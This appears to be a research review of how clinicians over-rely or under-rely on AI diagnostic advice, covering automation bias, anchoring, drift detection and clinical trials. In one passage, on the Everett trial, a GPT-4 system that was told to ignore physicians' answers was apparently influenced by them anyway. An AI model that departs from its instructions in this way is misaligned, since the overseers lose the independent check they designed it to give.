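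The figures may also understate how much the planted errors affected doctors who read them, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The study had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the course was useless. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

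OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with more capable models. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the newer models affect how often doctors will see such errors more than how doctors will respond to them.

### Switching to the machine's answer or drifting towards it

A doctor choosing a diagnosis either adopts the machine's answer or doesn't, but when the answer is a number, she can also move her own estimate part of the way towards it. Psychologists call it anchoring when an initial figure, accurate or not, shifts a person's estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately in their 2026 study of pathology experts.

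The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest. The researchers scored an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that a common type of DNA sequencing requires. They counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

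This happened 38 times in 560 estimates, or 7%. Anchoring was more widespread. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's prediction

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert copied it. When the researchers fitted a version of this model to all the estimates, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

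Suppose that 15% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI wrongly predicts 36%. An expert who first estimated 20% and gives the two figures equal weight ends at 28%, which is past the cutoff and counts as automation bias. A colleague who first estimated 10% and weighs the figures the same way ends at 23%. The AI has moved his estimate further and made it less accurate, but his case isn't counted because he is still below the cutoff. Rates based on yes-or-no decisions can therefore miss much of the AI's influence.

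Moving towards advice is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one. With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's help. But when they crossed the 25% line towards the AI's estimate, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times. The more accurate estimates did not obviously improve the decisions that depended on them.

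The 7% probably includes some changes of mind unrelated to the AI. An expert who estimates 24% for an image might estimate 27% two weeks later without AI help. No group repeated the task unaided, so nobody knows how often that happened.

### Who is misled, and when?

Most of the evidence suggests that clinicians who are more skilled at a task are less likely to follow wrong advice, though they still sometimes do. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. In Gaube's, radiologists did better than physicians with less training in reading X-rays. In the Swedish clinics, primary care doctors asked a cardiologist about nine of the misread ECGs, and the cardiologist corrected all nine.

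Among the radiologists in Gaube's study, those with more experience were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor anything else the researchers measured predicted who would follow bad advice. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, calls the evidence on experience conflicting, because growing familiarity with a technology can also lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts.

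These findings are easier to reconcile if experience with the task and experience with the machine have opposite effects. A radiologist who has read 50,000 mammograms can recognise a wrong rating, but if she has also seen the same software give the right rating 5,000 times, she has less reason to check the rating. Senior staff often have both kinds of experience, and few studies measure them separately.

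Parasuraman's volunteers monitored gauges well when they had nothing else to do, and many human factors researchers concluded that automation bias occurs only when people have competing tasks. Lyell's students had one task and still followed faulty alerts, and interruptions did not make them significantly worse. But the interruption appeared only for students who opened the drug reference, and the researchers left the others out of that comparison, so they tested interruptions only on students who had made at least some effort to check. Being called away once during a prescription is also much less demanding than working an evening on a busy ward.

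**Time pressure.** Rosbach's experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it, but chance could explain that difference because the cases were few and the answers varied widely. There is better evidence that the countdown made them rely on the AI more, as their average reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Earlier experiments outside medicine had mixed results, and in some of them people relied on automation less when they were short of time.

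**Difficulty.** Lyell's students did about as well on cases with 17 facts and eight drugs as on cases with six facts and three drugs. That was also true when they had no alerts, so the longer cases may not have been harder. For Gaube's physicians, the effect of advice varied a great deal by case. They did much better with good advice than with bad advice on two X-rays in which the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. Wrong advice seems to do most harm when it agrees with a mistake the clinician was already likely to make, which is also when she most needs help.

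### How far the experiments apply to patients

In all these experiments, researchers had the machine give wrong advice far more often than a hospital would accept. The advice was wrong for two of Gaube's eight X-rays, 12 of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms, half of the patients in Qazi's flawed-advice group and half of Lyell's scenarios with alerts. If errors had been rarer, the experiments would have needed many more participants.

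Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer, as Wolfe's search experiments suggest. People who see an obvious mistake every few cases also have more reason to become suspicious. For both reasons, the experiments on wrong advice could underestimate how often clinicians follow it in ordinary work. The error rates were at least steady within each condition; studies of systems that worsen over time measure something different.

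Other features have the opposite effect. Most participants worked at a computer on written cases or stored images, knew no one would be hurt, and may have given each case less thought than a real one. They couldn't examine the patient, repeat the test or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks, whereas the physicians in its own study received suggestions while talking to a simulated patient.

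Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In 2023 Schwartz and his co-authors asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a dangerous fungal meningitis in a patient with HIV. The plan was fluent and mostly sensible, but it recommended starting HIV drugs early, which a trial had shown to increase deaths. They then had GPT-4 review the plan, and the review described it as comprehensive. Both models are now obsolete, but the example shows a kind of error that only someone who knew the trial would catch, and that a researcher planting errors by hand might not think of.

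Evidence from a real clinic sometimes looks more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists worked with help from a chatbot called PreA and others worked without it. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received help, and did little better than chance. They took this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

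That conclusion is too strong. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, or if the doctors ignored it. The comparison shows that the chatbot didn't change the notes much overall, but this kind of comparison would miss the few patients for whom the chatbot was wrong and the doctor followed its advice.

Hardly any of this research follows patients to check for harm. The Swedish ECG study did, and none of the 12 patients who started unnecessary anticoagulants had a major bleed. However, the paper puts the usual rate at 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, so 12 patients treated for a full year would have about 0.3 to 0.5 in total. Even at the usual risk, the most likely result was no major bleeds.

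### What incident reports record

Hospitals and manufacturers also collect incident reports. PSQH describes a case in which a doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the screen of an automated dispensing cabinet displayed diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name. The nurse noticed that the screen didn't match the medication record, but trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and staff discovered the mistake.

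A report like this can show how automation bias happens. The nurse had both pieces of evidence in front of her and gave more weight to the machine's, which few experiments can show so clearly. But the report doesn't show how often nurses face the same conflict and believe the paper instead.

In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 safety events involving medical devices with machine learning, all reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and October 2021. Most involved a problem with the device, often with the data going into it. Problems with how people used the device were less common but about four times as likely to involve harm.

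Differences in reporting weaken that last comparison. A manufacturer's engineers may report a faulty image file that never affected anyone, but people seldom report a colleague's misjudgement unless it harmed a patient. Harmful cases could therefore make up a large share of the reported use problems even if most use problems do no harm.

The total of 266 is also implausibly low as a count of errors. In the Swedish region, which has about 200,000 inhabitants, one ECG program contributed to 12 unnecessary anticoagulant treatments in six months. If the region was typical, Sweden would have had about 1,200 a year. The extrapolation is crude, and Lyell's team did not study that program, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless most such errors never reach a database.

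Someone has to discover an error before it can be reported, and a doctor who accepts a false diagnosis usually believes it is true. In Sweden, later follow-up or the anticoagulation service corrected the diagnosis for only five of the 12 patients. Even a doctor who finds the mistake may see nothing to report about the machine, because ECG software that gets 9% of such diagnoses wrong is working about as well as its makers would expect. The record contains the doctor's diagnosis and signature, so a reviewer is likely to class the event as the doctor's error. Omission errors are even harder to trace because there may be no machine output on file.

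In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but individual clinicians report voluntarily. These rules don't cover much of the software in electronic records, including many prescribing alerts, because it falls outside the FDA's definition of a device.

Lindow and his co-authors avoided these problems by not using incident reports. They had experts reread every ECG that the software had diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, and they checked the patients' records to see what the doctors had done. This gave them the number of errors and the number of chances to make one. They needed only three expert readers, but they looked only at diagnoses the software had made. To find the patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed, they would have had to reread the other 12,000 or so ECGs.

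## Do clinicians notice when an AI system starts to fail?

A doctor can catch a misread ECG by comparing the tracing with the software's answer. Noticing that the software has started to misread ECGs more often requires evidence from more than one patient. She has to know roughly how often the software used to be wrong and how often it is wrong now, and judge whether the difference is more than chance. Most experiments on wrong advice kept the error rate steady, so they did not test whether clinicians notice such a change.

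### How a working system goes wrong

An AI system can lose accuracy even if no one alters it. This is usually called model drift or dataset shift, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* attributes it to changes in patients, clinical practice, coding, equipment, disease prevalence or how a hospital organises its work. The COVID-19 pandemic changed several of these at once, and models built before it performed unpredictably, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

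Changes to imaging equipment are harder to notice. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 British mammography systems and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. The audit did not measure how these differences affect an AI. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined the effect of a software update on models for an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a lump is. Some models still worked with the new software, but others generalised poorly. Vendors also update the AI itself, so a radiologist may be using a different version from the one she learned to trust.

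Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, recorded a shift while running Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. The AI recommends recalling a woman for more tests when its suspicion score passes a threshold, which the researchers had set using images from 2016. At one screening service, it would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team reviewed the numbers after about two weeks and changed the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

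The AI still separated cancers from normal scans as well as before, so the problem was an outdated threshold. Newer scanners may be part of the reason. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

Recall rates are available within days, and the AI's were more than double the human rates. A rise in missed cancers would have taken much longer to find, because the same researchers needed 39 months of follow-up to count them in their older data. Even the recall rates varied so much from week to week that Kelly and his co-workers thought drift would be hard to detect.

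### Forty heart sounds

Kelly's team looked at totals, whereas Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians notice a decline while working through cases one at a time. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers described the AI as 96% accurate but had edited its advice to get worse with every block of ten recordings.

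| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false positive | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false positives, 1 false negative | Above the AI's, below unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false positives, 2 false negatives | Above the AI's, below unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false positives, 5 false negatives | 58.33%, below unaided level |

The AI was always wrong in the last block. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer participants gave matched the AI's, so their error rate of about 42% was also the rate at which they agreed with it. They rejected its answer more often than not, which is some protection, but they would have done better without the AI.

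By the end, the AI had been wrong in 20 of 40 cases. Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned falling reliability without being prompted. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. The question was also a hint, so the second figure may include some people who noticed the decline only when asked.

Half the participants had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before the machine can influence them. The other half saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block those who answered first scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for the others. They were also no better at noticing the decline, which eight of 24 reported when asked, compared with ten of 24 in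 the other group.

The evidence does not establish that thinking first does harm. The effect of the AI's decline differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but a t-test on the published averages for the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence that thinking first failed to help is stronger. The think-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first block, so these participants had often reached the right answer and then changed it.

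Physicians' average confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale between the first and last blocks, and their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Schlicker and her co-authors say confidence fell faster, because the think-first group's confidence in their own first answers had dropped detectably by block 3, while trust didn't drop detectably until block 4. They suggest that physicians began to doubt their own judgment before they doubted the AI.

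The difference in timing is weak evidence for that. Participants rated their confidence on every case but their trust only twice per block, and their trust ratings varied more, so a similar fall in trust would take longer to detect. But participants also became less sure of their first answers, even though those answers were no less accurate than before, and this is stronger evidence.

This could happen to a sensible person. The paper describes no step at which participants learned the right answer, so their main evidence was how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. She should expect to disagree with it in 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 22.4% of cases, and to be wrong in 86% of those, so deferring to it is reasonable at first. If the AI is always wrong, she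 will disagree with it in 80% of cases. That is far too often for both of her beliefs to be true, but she can't tell from the disagreements which one to drop. The researchers gave participants a figure for the AI's accuracy but none for their own.

If the clinician had learned the outcomes, three errors in a row would have been nearly enough for her to conclude that the system was failing. A system that is 96% accurate gets all three cases wrong in only about one of every 16,000 sets of three.

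The study has several limitations. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, and it is unclear how much of that block's result comes from the mismatch. Real systems seldom fall from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. A slower decline would give clinicians more time to notice, but it would also be less obvious.

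### Sixty patients and a wrong label

Seeing patients' outcomes might help clinicians notice when an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

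In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 participants, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
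|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants treated according to the labels and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

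Their own decisions made the AI's labels look more accurate than they were. They withheld a working drug from many patients in the "less sensitive" group, so about 48% of that group recovered, compared with 65% of the other. A doctor who looked only at recovery rates would have thought the AI was right. Hospital software that influences treatment can make its own predictions look accurate in the same way.

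Comparing only treated patients would have removed this distortion, but a typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, observed recovery rates often differ by 15 percentage points by chance, even when the true rates are identical. It was therefore not obviously unreasonable for participants to keep some belief in the labels. Vinas and her co-authors acknowledge that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference by doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the AI might be experimental.

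Small samples don't explain the high ratings in the second experiment. A typical participant treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which would put the drug's effect at zero, give or take about 23 points. The ratings of 47 and 68 are well outside that range. In both experiments, the rating for the "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, which is the recovery rate among treated patients and the answer someone would give if they ignored the untreated ones. This mistake may have little to do with AI. People tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no group without labels for comparison. It also had no group that received labels from a human expert, so the gap of about 20 points between the two categories shows that labels influenced the ratings, but not whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI.

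The AI was wrong from the first patient, so the study tested whether people learn from outcomes, not whether they notice a decline. The task was also much simpler than clinical work, with one decision and no patient history. Participants found out what happened to every patient within seconds, which should have made learning easier than in a hospital, where doctors rarely get such feedback.

### How many cases does it take?

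Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A hospital wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects the fall 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

n = (1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ (0.95 − 0.85)²,

where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 the chance of detection. The result is 43.4, or 44 cases with verified outcomes. An exact calculation asks for 52, with an alarm if six or more are wrong.

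The next table assumes that a doctor uses the system for ten patients a week and that her hospital has 50 such doctors.

| Outcomes | One doctor reaches 44 cases in | The hospital reaches 44 cases in |
|---|---|---|
| All known at once | About a month | Less than a day |
| One in five known at once | 22 weeks | About three days |
| One in five known, after six months | About 11 months | Just over six months |

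Missing outcomes slow detection by the same proportion for the hospital and the doctor, which hardly matters to the hospital but makes the test nearly useless to the doctor. Delayed outcomes add the same six months for each, which removes most of the hospital's advantage. A hospital can avoid some of the wait by planting test cases with known answers.

The decline is harder for the doctor to notice than the table shows, because she is unlikely to keep a tally of errors. In 44 cases, she should expect about two errors when the system is at its best and between six and seven after its performance falls. Over 22 weeks, that is one extra error every five weeks, among everything else that goes wrong in a clinic. If she recognises only half of the errors, she needs about 92 cases instead of 44 to notice the decline.

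If doctors order a confirming test only when the AI reports a disease, the hospital will learn about false positives but rarely about the patients the AI missed, however many cases it collects. Checking the AI's performance every month also produces false alarms. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

A system may also stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, device generation or patient group, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns. Suppose a tenth of patients go through a new scanner, on which accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Overall accuracy falls only to 94%, and detecting that would take about 3,100 verified cases. If the hospital tracked the new scanner separately, it would need 44 verified cases from that scanner, which it would have after about 440 patients in all. A radiologist who works on that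 scanner might notice the problem before anyone analysing the totals does, but the hospital may only find out if someone asks her.

Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue for sharing the work of detecting malfunctions. They think hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than busy physicians, because they can track changes across many patients, and that physicians should contribute what they see in the clinic.

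### What hospitals do after installation

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning in their records evaluated and monitored it after introduction, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Of the same hospitals, 70.7% had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 56.9% had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and "monitoring" could mean comparing predictions with verified outcomes or just counting alerts.

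*From Algorithm to Bedside* makes the more pessimistic claim that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, but it gives no count. Both claims can be true if hospitals check their tools without repeating the tests that justified buying them. Research does little to settle the matter. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on deployed systems, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

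AI may also be unusually easy to monitor in radiology. In Kelly's study a person read every mammogram too, so the researchers could compare the AI's recall rate with a human one from the first week. A ward that uses a deterioration score usually has no second opinion on every patient. When nurses act on a high score and the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether they prevented a collapse or responded to a false alarm.

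## Does a clinician's review improve on the machine's own answer?

A clinician accepts or changes the AI's answer before it reaches the patient, so a hospital that measures only the AI's accuracy doesn't know how accurate the final answers are. Their accuracy depends on three numbers: the AI's accuracy (a), the share of its right answers that the clinician keeps (k), and the share of its wrong answers that the clinician replaces with right ones (c).

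joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of every 100 cases, and the clinician keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. The clinician then corrects 4 errors but introduces 4.5, so the pair gets 89.5 cases right, slightly fewer than the AI would have got alone.

Her review raises accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − k)

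The next table gives the share of wrong answers she has to correct to break even.

| AI's accuracy | If she spoils 5% of right answers | If she spoils 1% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

Under this formula, over-reliance cannot make the pair less accurate than the AI alone, because accepting a wrong answer leaves it unchanged. The pair becomes less accurate than the AI when the clinician rejects correct answers. Over-reliance is harmful when she accepts a wrong answer but would have decided correctly without the AI.

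Küper's study of dermatologists shows how much accuracy clinicians can lose by relying too little on AI. The AI was right 79% of the time, but the dermatologists' final answers were right only 65% of the time. Their final answer was wrong in 1,251 cases where the AI was right, and right in only 490 cases where the AI was wrong. The study's strict scoring accounts for part of the gap.

### Better than the doctor, or better than the machine?

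Studies of clinicians who use AI compare them with two baselines: clinicians without AI, and the AI alone. The first comparison helps a hospital decide whether to buy a system, and the second helps it decide whether a clinician should review every answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can outperform those without AI by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. People who did this would add nothing to the AI's answers.

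Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

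The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. When people were more accurate, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People working alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake and 81% of bird pictures. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

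Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews and 5% of the birds. Someone who chose correctly whenever either was right would score 88% and 95%, roughly 15 points above the better of the two in each task. The room for improvement would therefore be similar, but only the people classifying birds did better than both, which supports the suggestion.

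The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

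The negative figures also exaggerate the problem slightly. They compare the pair with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, and when the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly luck. The comparison therefore uses a choice made with hindsight, but a hospital has to choose before it knows the scores. This effect can't account for much of the loss in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

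### Doctors who had the AI's help and scored below it

In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues reported experiments in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while the patient's clinical history did. The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading and mistakenly treated the two as independent. When a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, for example, the radiologist may count the same evidence twice. Agarwal's team concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

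Goh and colleagues found a similar result in a trial in late 2023. They gave 50 physicians up to six written cases in an hour and let half of them use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. However, the physicians who used the model had to question it themselves, and many were new to it. They may never have seen the answer it gave when the researchers prompted it, so their lower scores do not show that they rejected that answer.

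Several of the same researchers then tried to fix this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In the winter of 2024–25, they gave the same cases to 70 American physicians, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through each case in a fixed order. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, while the other answered first and then pasted their answers into the system. The AI could also list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

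Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources such as medical websites. The 75% came from the second group's answers before it saw the AI's, so part of that group's gain may have come from a second look at the case. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient.

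Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the system's design. But experience could also explain some of it, since about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its score was not statistically significantly different from the physicians' scores, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to show that the physicians did as well as the AI.

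When physicians saw the AI's answer after giving their own, their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers, but it seems to have been influenced by them anyway, which would make it less likely to correct the physician's mistakes.

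A larger study of cancer treatment found a bigger gap. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases. Plans earned up to 100 points for including what experts had listed as necessary for an acceptable plan in each case. Physicians averaged 53 points unaided, 61 with a search tool that used the AI's knowledge base, and 66 with the AI. The AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it, and they were shorter, so length does not explain their higher scores. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the AI. The score also measures what a plan mentions, which may differ from how well a patient would do on it.

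| Study | What it measured | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Skin lesions classified correctly | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
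| Wang and colleagues | Required content in treatment plans | 53 points | 66 points | About 85 points |

All of these studies used images or written cases, which favours the AI. Someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to write down. A doctor in a clinic has to do this herself, and an AI that reads her notes depends on how well she does it.

### What happened when patients were involved

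The strongest evidence that AI helps in real care comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

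*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. But the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. That reduction was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

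MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI read alone. It does provide some evidence about how much review is necessary. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, so nearly nine in ten mammograms had one human reader instead of two, with no sign that this caused harm. The AI helped partly by selecting which mammograms warranted a second reader. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results in experiments that divided the work between person and AI, though they caution that other features of those experiments could explain this.

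Another option is to hide the AI's score from the radiologists during their first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the score. A high score sent the case to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This design did better than two radiologists alone. It kept the AI from influencing the first reading and prevented the readers from dismissing its warning before the meeting.

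There is less evidence of this kind for language models. The largest trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three years of training provide most of the care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. For half of the officers, GPT-4o checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes, with red alerts for the most serious. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that a child she referred to a specialist after the AI's prompt turned out to need treatment and possibly surgery, and "would have just gone home" without the prompt.

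The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged to have occurred in 2.2% of patients seen by officers with AI and 2.0% of those seen by officers without it. The two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer the estimate favoured the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval included 1, the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

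Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that officers with AI were clearly more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failure because most patients in primary care recover within two weeks anyway.

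Another possible reason is that officers often did not follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these fell outside the 918 cases with good advice, so at least 634 were among them.

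This is the best evidence so far of under-reliance on a language model in real care. However, the experts worked from the records, and an officer may have had an unrecorded reason for her decision, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test. No one measured how many treatment failures the officers would have prevented by following the advice. Still, a review of harm that counted only the cases where officers accepted wrong advice would have missed most of what went wrong with these alerts.

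Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and classed the findings of 121 as positive. A study could count as positive because staff worked faster or liked the system, and Strong and colleagues warn against treating the total as an estimate of how well AI works. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Of 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured patient outcomes.

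*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) still describes the effects on decisions and patients in primary care as uncertain.

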